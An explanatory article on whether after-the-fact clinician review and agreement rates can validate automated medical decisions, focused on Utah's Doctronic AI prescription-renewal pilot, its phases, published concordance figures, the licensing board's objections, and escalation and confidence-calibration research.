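# After-the-fact clinician review as validation of automated medical decisions

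## What after-the-fact review is and what it is asked to prove

An automated medical decision is one that takes effect without a clinician approving it first. For example, a program might renew a blood-pressure prescription and send the order straight to the pharmacy, or examine a photograph of the retina and tell the patient to return in a year. After-the-fact review, also called retrospective review, is a clinician's check of a decision after it has taken effect. The reviewer opens the record, looks at what the system did, and accepts the decision or objects to it. The share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer accepts is the agreement rate, or concordance.

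Companies and officials now offer that rate as evidence of safety. In Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) invited the medical licensing board to look at "AI-to-physician concordance rates" when it evaluates the system. Whether the rate can serve as evidence of safety depends on how the review works, starting with what kind of check it is.

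### Aids, approvals and automated decisions

In after-the-fact review, a clinician first looks at an automated medical decision after it has taken effect, when the pharmacy already has the prescription or the patient already has the result. In pre-issuance review, the system also produces a complete decision, such as a 90-day renewal, but a clinician checks it before it takes effect. Much other medical software makes no decisions and only aids the clinician. For example, a program may mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram, but the radiologist interprets the spot, and the patient receives the radiologist's reading.

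The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes for medical services in the United States, makes similar distinctions. In the version the association's editorial panel accepted in May 2026, assistive software supplies relevant data without interpreting them, augmentative software computes a score or index, and autonomous software reaches a conclusion by itself. The previous edition, *Appendix S* (2025), gave an example of each: a risk assessment from an electrocardiogram, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries, and retinal imaging. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II the software acts, but only after a clinician has had a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III the software starts the treatment or other action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

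"Autonomous" in this sense therefore covers more than automated decisions. Level III software makes automated decisions, but Level I software does not, because nothing happens until a clinician acts. Whether Level II software makes an automated decision depends on whether anyone answers the alert.

These differences matter because evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to another. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed trials of diagnostic software in screening, colonoscopy and stroke care. In nearly all of them a clinician remained responsible for the final decision, so the trials measured a clinician and a program working together. The exception was a trial of a system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. It measured the system alone, because no specialist reread the images at the point of care. Among 900 people with diabetes, the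 system flagged 87.2% of those who had the condition and cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

Several parts of medicine use automated decisions and later checks on them. Prescription renewal is the newest example. In image reading, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports that the retinal system, now called LumineticsCore, makes its diagnosis "without human oversight". In an earlier example from cervical screening, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies All Clear Samples* reported that Britain's screening authority had approved a device that could clear up to 25% of smears with no human examination. The same problem arises when health insurers let software approve or refuse payment for a treatment and a clinician looks at the file only afterwards, for instance on appeal.

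### Three jobs for one review

A reviewer of finished cases may be doing several jobs at once, which is why people confuse them. One is correcting individual cases, such as finding a renewal that should not have gone out and calling the patient. Another is monitoring quality over time, so that a jump in objections after a software update prompts an investigation. A third is validation, which means providing evidence that the system's error rate, weighted by harm, is low enough for a stated use.

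The American rules for medical laboratories, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, require both an initial study of a test and routine checks once it is in use, and the checks cannot replace the study. A laboratory that introduces a test it developed itself must establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity before it reports any patient's result. After that, the laboratory must also run control procedures that catch immediate errors and track accuracy over time. For a test with a yes-or-no result, it must run at least one known positive and one known negative sample on each day of testing.

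Some researchers follow the same division with chatbots. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for a trial of a system that answers patients' questions after a procedure to open blocked coronary arteries. Independent experts checked its answers to a set of clinical questions before the trial. During the trial, trained researchers read every log daily to find unsafe answers, and two clinical experts score a random 20% of answers each week. The team uses the errors to update the system weekly. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but it also means that the system in the last month of the trial is not quite the one the experts validated.

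Good correction can't double as validation, mainly because a count of corrected errors leaves out the ones the reviewer missed, and often also because of how the cases reached the reviewer. Cervical screening shows both problems. When an American laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or a cancer, it must re-read any negative smears it holds from that patient's previous five years, and amend the report if a discrepancy affects her present care. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* describes a similar re-reading of 61 negative smears from 41 women diagnosed with cervical cancer within the following five and a half years. On the second reading, 16 smears were abnormal, two were unsatisfactory and 43 were still negative.

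The exercise found real mistakes, but it could not give the error rate for screening as a whole because the researchers had selected only smears that were followed by cancer. The second reader's agreement with the first on the 43 does not show whether those slides held nothing abnormal at the time or whether both readers missed the same abnormality.

Monitoring also falls short because it is built to detect change, so it would not flag a system that was wrong one time in ten in January and is still wrong one time in ten in June. Clinicians who handle cases one at a time may not notice a high error rate either. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88%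 of its alerts were false. The program was an aid, so clinicians saw its output every day, but they saw it one patient at a time and could not judge its performance across a population.

If a system has had little testing before launch, validation may still fall to the review by default. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence from before the Utah launch limited. The state plans to relax physician review in steps as the system proves safe in each phase, so the review helps determine whether the system can continue with less review.

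After-the-fact review may come too late to prevent harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient can collect the tablets the same afternoon, so a reviewer who objects on the third day can stop the remaining doses but not those already taken. A wrong refusal can also cause harm, because the patient may run out of medicine before anyone reviews the decision. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned Utah's medical board that inappropriately interrupting therapy, like inappropriately continuing it, can cause serious harm.

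A review can measure the error rate equally well when it is done late, because an error found after a month counts the same as one found after an hour. But patients are exposed to the errors while reviewers collect the evidence. If a system errs in 2% of its decisions, about twenty wrong decisions will already be in effect when a retrospective review of 1,000 begins.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The numbers are invented.

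| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Decision is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Here it is 10 in 100, or 10%. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong, here 4 in 10, or 40%. The false objection rate, *f*, is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer rejects, here 2 in 90, or about 2%. The agreement rate is 94%.

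The system's true error rate is 10%, but whoever runs the review sees only the bottom row. Counting the six rejections as the system's mistakes would give an error rate of 6%, and two of those rejections were wrong.

Filling in the upper rows requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, against which to score each decision. In cervical screening, the tissue biopsy often provides one, and American laboratories must compare their reports of high-grade lesions and cancers with the biopsy result when they have it. Prescription renewals have no equivalent test, but a panel of physicians with the full record might serve as the standard, or in some cases the patient's later course. The reviewer's own verdict can't serve, because if "wrong" means "rejected by the reviewer", then *s* is 100% and *f* is zero by definition, and the six accepted errors no longer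 count as errors.

The table also counts all wrong decisions equally, but validation must account for how serious each one is. The list of drugs in the Utah agreement includes vitamin C and apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. One mistaken renewal of each would lower an agreement rate by the same amount, provided the reviewer noticed both.

### The case for asking clinicians

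The most obvious merit of clinician agreement as evidence is its low cost. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* argues that studies of a system in live use take a great deal of money and effort, and are hard to justify without some earlier sign that its recommendations are clinically sound. The researchers therefore had ten primary care clinicians review 80 patient encounters each, without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from a model or from practising clinicians. Each reviewer received $1,000, or $12.50 an encounter. The cost argument supports asking clinicians first, but the researchers did not present it as a reason to skip the later studies.

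Quick checks can also be effective. Cervical laboratories in Wales rechecked every slide that the first reader had judged negative or inadequate, spending 60 seconds on each. According to *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh programme, experts recommended this over re-reading 10% of negative slides at normal speed because it was as sensitive in preventing false negatives.

Clinicians are also used as judges because the law already entrusts prescribing to licensed professionals, and because a clinician can object for a reason that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Even renewals can require this judgment. The American College of Physicians lists new symptoms, overdue laboratory tests, other illnesses and changed treatment goals among the reasons a familiar drug can become the wrong one.

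The strongest argument is that it is unfair to hold software to a test that clinicians don't face. Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah agreement, points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. A second doctor seldom checks those renewals. The advocacy group Independent Women goes further in *AI-Aided Prescription Renewal Pilot Project Covers Safety Bases* (2026). It cites a 99.2% match between the system's decisions and physicians', adds that some doctors agree with each other less often, and calls the result "a stellar safety record".

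The 99.2% figure comes from a comparison of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, a different task from renewals. In the same encounters, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time, so in at least 18% of cases the two agreed on treatment but not on the leading diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months of the pilot itself, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended.

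The fairness argument still stands after those corrections, but it is weaker than it looks. Experts interviewed in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) want AI prescribers to meet standards akin to those for human doctors, who go through years of testing and training before they get a licence. Light checks on a doctor's renewals are acceptable partly because the doctor has already been vetted. Where mistakes are common enough and hard enough to see, individual decisions are checked too. Before releasing results, American laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the smears that their human screeners call negative. A program with a blind spot about one drug interaction also endangers everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

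So agreement deserves some weight, and the dispute is over how much. The American College of Physicians told the Utah board that concordance rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It wants evaluations to check whether the system misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or wrongly approves or denies refills. Sánchez similarly argues that when clinicians almost never override a machine's recommendations, the reason may be an accurate model, a run of simple cases, a workflow that leaves no opportunity to disagree, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

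A 94% agreement rate can be interpreted in all of the same ways. For agreement to indicate safety, at a minimum, the decisions that are reviewed must resemble those that aren't, and the reviewer must be likely to object when a decision is wrong.

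## The Utah prescription renewal pilot

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians at first check the chatbot's renewals before they are issued, and later check them only afterwards. In July 2026 Perrone reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill order and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The figures published before then on how often physicians agreed with the chatbot therefore come from review before issuance, although the state will use them to decide whether to stop requiring that review.

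The pilot runs under Utah's "regulatory sandbox", in which the state sets aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. Doctronic and two state agencies signed a twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The first renewals followed in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on them.

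### From identity check to pharmacy

Under the agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees, a patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares the name on the label with the patient's. If it can't match the name or read the details, the chatbot gives the patient an address for technical support and the request goes no further.

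Next, the system queries Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician instead of deciding it automatically.

If the prescription is current, the chatbot interviews the patient. It confirms the drug, the dose and the condition being treated, and asks whether the drug is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and any laboratory tests the drug requires. Much of the clinical information therefore comes from the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy separately considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record.

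The system then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case. An approved prescription goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, labeled as AI-generated. In the first phase, a physician must also approve it before it reaches the pharmacy. The pharmacist can refer a prescription back to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. A language model also reviews every conversation for quality and safety.

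The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs originally had 192 entries. Butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, have since been removed. That probably explains why later reports give totals of 191 or 190.

### Three phases without a pass mark

As signed in October 2025, the agreement divides the pilot into three phases, each with its own form of review.

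| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Patient satisfaction; time taken to renew |

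In the first two phases, the physicians are supposed to judge the final decision and whether the chatbot took an accurate history, screened properly for drug interactions and reasoned soundly about symptoms. Phase three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of performance and clinical outcomes.

The contract lists physician concordance as a benchmark in every phase but sets no numerical threshold for it or for any other benchmark. A reader therefore can't tell whether 90% concordance would be enough to start phase two, or whether 80% would end the pilot.

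This fits poorly with the state's general description of its clinical pilots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" with the clinicians checking it before it moves to lighter monitoring, and a tool that misses the benchmark does not advance. Doctronic still needs the office's approval to enter phase two, and the office can end the agreement at any time. But without a number fixed in advance, officials can see the result before deciding what is good enough.

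Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report with separate agreement rates for the requests it accepted and those it denied. The company must report complaints and any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient is harmed by a renewal and tells only their own doctor, the harm may never appear in those reports.

### Conflicting accounts of the phases

Published descriptions of the first phase differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients, and Stanford Law School repeated that figure in March 2026. In April, a state spokesperson told the trade publication MedPage Today that physicians had to review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class (story reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026).

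Both accounts were right at different times, because the parties changed the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says each medication group now advances separately, once 250 prescriptions have been filled within it. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which is not quite what the agreement specified. One patient can renew several drugs, and the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third.

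The change makes phase one much longer. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, eye and women's health drugs. If these are the groups the office means, physicians must now check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list can leave phase one.

The groups are still broad, however. One includes both aspirin and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Under the rule as the office describes it, 250 prescriptions, mostly for aspirin, could move all three drugs to after-the-fact review.

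The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision. The agreement is the better authority, because any change to the review plan needs written approval, and the state's list of contract changes includes the new 250 rule and the two deleted drugs but no reduction in phase two review. In its April letter to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce also described clinician review soon after each prescription in phase two, with random sampling only in phase three. The 10% figure may have been confused with the 5 to 10% in the last phase. It is unclear whether the 1,000 in phase two now also applies to each group, since the office's account of the amendment covers only the 250.

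### The results published in May

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed the cases the first had questioned and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician agreed. Because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, the second review could raise this figure but not lower it.

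The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

It is easier to see how these percentages fit together if they are applied to 1,000 cases:

- The system recommends 720 renewals. The first physician accepts about 655 and questions 65.
- The second physician accepts about 43 of those 65, which leaves about 22 that neither physician accepted.
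- The system escalates 280 cases. Physicians think about 193 of these needed a physician and 87 did not.

On these figures, the first physician agreed with the system's decision in about 848 of 1,000 cases (85%). This is lower than either published rate for renewals because it counts unnecessary escalations as disagreements. More than half of the disagreements came from the system being too cautious, which takes up patients' time but is less worrying than a dangerous renewal. The state likewise called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

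Fierce Healthcare pointed out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The sample was also small. Doctronic's interest in a high rate is a good reason to want a count from someone else, though it does not show that its physicians were lenient. The state had begun an independent review by the time of that report.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gave a more favourable summary, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. The May figures can't establish this, because second physicians saw only the renewals that a colleague had already questioned. Their answers don't show how often two physicians would agree about an ordinary request.

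About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the cases in which its system and its physicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings give some evidence of how serious the disagreements were, which a percentage alone does not, but they came from the company and cover only errors that a physician noticed.

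The same update mentioned an outside team that had tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users, but it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

### The figures to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data from Doctronic's reports to the state for January to September 2026, and the public radio station KUER published the data on 22 October. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter at most.

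That is hard to reconcile with a system that recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Many requests may have ended early, for example because the patient gave up or the photograph was unreadable, and the May percentages may cover only the cases that reached a recommendation. Alternatively, "completed by the AI" may exclude renewals in which a physician had to step in. The two figures probably have different denominators, so the 72% should not be applied to the 2,317 requests.

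In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. That is roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600 renewals. If the 72% did apply to all 2,317 requests, there would have been nearly 1,700 recommendations, and the share would be under 1%. Neither percentage is the system's error rate, because one or both physicians may have missed some wrong renewals.

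Doctronic publicly reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. In the autumn, the state was still checking the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that it verifies key figures and that the law requires audits of a company during its agreement. For most of the pilot's first year, though, the public had only agreement rates from Doctronic's own physicians.

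If only the AI's completed renewals count towards the new thresholds, the September count means that at most two medication groups could have reached 250 by the end of that month, and even those would have needed the office's approval to advance. Most of the drug list would therefore still have been in phase one. Under the original rule of 250 patients, the whole list might already have been eligible to move on.

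The agreement's first twelve months ended in October 2026. The office had said that any continuation would require a decision and would not be automatic. In November, Nonalgorithmic was still describing the service as available.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the pilot after it was running. The members who signed argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

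Members of the state medical board also objected to being left out of the plan's approval, although the agreement provided for sharing benchmark results with the board. Perrone reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot incorporated many of their suggestions. The department considered the pilot to be "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician approved every renewal in phase one. It also complained that the board should have acted in a public meeting, and invited board members to review the data and help assess future proposals.

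The department's answer is a good reason not to suspend phase one. It does much less to address the board's main worry about renewals without a clinician's assessment, which begin in phase two. For the later phases, the department relied on the chatbot's interview, which it said mirrors a clinician's decision-making.

The disagreement is therefore about whether an interview can replace the assessment the board described. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when he sees them after six months. In the version published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A chatbot can ask about ulcers, but a patient with an undiagnosed one will answer no, and a physician who reviews the transcript later will read the same answer. However, the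 chatbot asks more questions than a clinician who renews a prescription without contacting the patient.

The American College of Physicians sided with the board in June. It acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but objected to the goal of eventually letting renewals proceed without a physician's prior approval. It argued that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a condition is getting worse or that a drug is causing complications.

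Consumer advocates, including Public Citizen, opposed the pilot from the start. The day after the announcement, Mole (2026) reported in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* that public advocates were calling it "dangerous". Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that critics were also concerned about "autonomous medical practice". This objection is partly one of principle, so a higher agreement rate would not necessarily answer it.

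Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised different problems in a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget's summary, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

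Doctronic's plans make the warning about later changes relevant. After the May results, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would be a reasonable response to overcaution, but the 91% would then describe an earlier version of the system, and the new version would automatically renew some prescriptions that used to go to a physician.

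The state currently holds that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, that companies must insure themselves against AI-related malpractice, and that patients keep their legal remedies. Those remedies may be hard to use. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article cited by Nonalgorithmic.

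The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state office to discuss proposals.

### The newer pilots

Utah has approved several other clinical pilots, and at least one has pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

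The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same stages for Legion as in Doctronic's original plan, but counts requests rather than patients. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and agreement must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. Monthly random sampling follows.

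Neither of Doctronic's published rates, 91% and 97%, would meet the first of those thresholds. The comparison is rough, because the two companies may count agreement differently and Legion's drug list is much narrower. Still, it shows that the choice of threshold can determine whether a system passes.

A third renewal pilot, from August AI, follows the same general pattern. A physician reviews each recommended refill before it reaches a pharmacist, and the company can send refills directly only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement.

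Stevens (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that Utah was also launching two pilots that go beyond renewals, in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne and recommend treatment from a list of approved creams and other topical drugs. The patient needs no earlier prescription, so the system has no previous clinician's choice to rely on. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

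The physical therapy pilot, run by Expect Fitness, covers assessments, symptom screening and conservative exercises. For pilots that involve diagnosis, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a licensed clinician to review the system's work before it changes anyone's care. The office allows lighter supervision only when evidence supports it, not on a set schedule.

The state has also changed how it vets companies. Outside evaluators will run clinical and technical checks on new proposals before approval, in addition to review by practising clinicians and the medical board's working group. According to the state's slides for the board, about 40 proposals were awaiting evaluation.

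## How escalation decides which cases a clinician sees

In the first months of the Utah pilot, the system escalated 28% of cases to a physician. As long as physicians also check every renewal, a failure to escalate matters less, because a physician will see the case anyway. In the pilot's last phase, though, physicians will check only 5 to 10% of renewals. If the system then renews a prescription it should have escalated, and neither the patient nor the pharmacist objects, there will be at most a 10% chance that a physician sees the case.

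### What triggers an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as the Utah pilot's rule about newer prescriptions with a different dose. Anyone can read and test such a rule, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw.

A system can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right and escalate the case to a clinician if the estimate falls below a threshold. With a language model, the developer can have the model output its confidence as a number or calculate the estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires escalation when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not include the thresholds or the system's method for measuring complexity.

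Conflicting data also trigger escalation under the agreement, for example when the label lists two tablets a day but the patient reports taking one. This check needs two sources for the same fact, so it can't catch a mistake in something that only the patient reports.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. These requests are valuable because they can draw on knowledge the system doesn't have. A pharmacist might remember dispensing a drug the patient forgot to mention. But a patient who feels well has little reason to ask, and a pharmacist may see nothing unusual about a familiar drug at a familiar dose.

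Developers often combine triggers. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a program that flags a prescription if either a rule or a statistical model identifies a problem. When two pharmacists checked every prescription on selected days, they found no prescription needing intervention that the program had missed. The researchers urged caution about that result because each validation period lasted only one to five days and few prescriptions needed intervention. They also pointed out that the either-or design made alerts easy to trigger.

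### Where to set the threshold

Suppose patients make 10,000 renewal requests, and 444 of them need a clinician because an automatic renewal would be wrong. The system gives each request a risk score, escalates those that score above a threshold and approves the rest. The table compares three possible thresholds using invented numbers.

| Threshold | Escalated | Rightly escalated | Wrongly approved | Error rate among approvals |
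|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 370 | 74 | 1.5% |
| Middle | 2,800 | 300 | 144 | 2.0% |
| Loose | 1,800 | 260 | 184 | 2.2% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one adds 1,000 physician reviews and prevents 40 wrong approvals, or one for every 25 reviews. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one adds 2,200 reviews and prevents 70 more wrong approvals, or one for every 31 reviews. At five minutes a review, the second step adds about 183 hours of physicians' time.

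The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with the burden of a review, including the patient's wait. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans, credits Chow's "reject option" with formalising this trade-off between error and abstention. In the simplest version, if a wrong approval is as bad as 30 reviews, the system should escalate whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 30. The middle threshold is then the best of the three. If a wrong approval is as bad as 50 reviews, the strict threshold is better, and at 20 the loose one is.

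A single escalation threshold for a whole drug list is hard to defend, because preventing one mistaken renewal of apixaban could justify thousands of reviews, while preventing one mistaken renewal of vitamin C may not justify one.

The calculation also needs an accurate estimate of the chance of error. Developers usually fit these estimates to data that resemble the patients they expect to serve. *Answer or Defer?* warns that the decisions shift when the mix of cases changes. If a service tested on healthy forty-year-olds begins to attract patients in their eighties, the same threshold may let through a different share of errors.

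### Errors that trigger nothing

An escalation threshold can help only with requests that the system rates as risky. It misses some wrong renewals because the system's data lack the fact that makes them wrong. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal et al., 2026, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) notes that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes the article's conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

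For example, the safe use of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone on Utah's list, depends on blood tests. Suppose a patient's blood test last week showed that her dose is too high, but nobody has told her yet. The chatbot asks whether she has had her test, and she truthfully says yes. She reports no symptoms, and her label matches the prescription network. No rule fires and no data conflict, so the system renews the wrong dose with high confidence. A stricter threshold would catch her request only by also escalating the many sound requests that look just like it.

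A developer can write a rule that escalates requests with missing data, such as any levothyroxine request without a recent laboratory result on file. The Utah system seems to do something like this in some cases, since TechTarget lists the need for new laboratory work among the system's reasons for escalating. But if a service never receives laboratory results, this rule would send every levothyroxine request to a physician, and automation would save no physician time on that drug. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list better health record requirements among the changes to the pilot, which might make missing results less common.

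Other medical software has the same limitation. The program in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* examined each prescription without information about the patient's earlier medicines, allergies, or kidney and liver function. The researchers acknowledged that some dosing decisions can't be settled without laboratory values. Their program was an aid to pharmacists, but an automated renewal that lacks the same information goes straight to the pharmacy.

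### How well confidence predicts error

A system can also be confidently wrong when it has all the relevant facts. How often this happens depends on how closely its confidence tracks its accuracy. In a well-calibrated system the two match, so answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five language models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Adding warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete hardly changed the models' answers. GPT-5 got 82 to 84% right whatever the wording, and its confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy, which is safer than overconfidence. It was the only fairly well-calibrated model of the five.

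The researchers then replaced the correct answer to each question with the option "insufficient information". Some models kept choosing a wrong answer with high confidence. The test resembles the levothyroxine problem because the right response is to notice that something is missing. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5's result suggests that calibration can improve.

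Good average calibration can hide failures on particular kinds of case. The model tested in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was right every time, with an average confidence between 75% and 85%. But when a patient had conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73% (70% when wrong and 76% when right). A threshold high enough to escalate most of those errors would probably also escalate many correct answers to easier cases. Nine trials are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how a confidence threshold can fail on the ambiguous cases it is meant to catch.

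A model's confidence may also be nearly useless on harder questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested whether confidence could be used to decide when a model should look up medical literature before answering. On specialist-level questions, confidence was close to chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and five methods of correcting it failed. One method could identify which of two exams a question came from, but not which questions the model would get wrong.

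That study concerned the decision to look something up, but the decision to call a clinician has the same structure. It recommends using signals from outside the model, such as a separate estimate of how difficult a question is, and looking things up by default in subjects where nobody has tested the model's confidence. Similarly, a renewal service would escalate every request for a group of drugs until someone has checked whether low confidence predicts errors in that group.

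The method of measuring confidence also matters. *Answer or Defer?* cites Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who compared nine methods across five models that interpret medical images and found that the methods differed most on high-confidence cases. An automated service would decide those cases without a clinician, so a calibration score averaged over all cases is weak evidence about them.

Renewals are probably easier than specialist examination questions, since another clinician has already chosen the drug. None of these studies gives an error rate for renewals, but they undermine the assumption that a system will escalate the cases it is likely to get wrong.

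### Learning when to defer

Researchers can train a second program to decide whether the system or the clinician should handle each case, instead of choosing a threshold by hand. This approach, called learned deferral, also accounts for the clinician's weaknesses. A case that is hard for the system may be even harder for the available clinician, and handing it over then makes the result worse.

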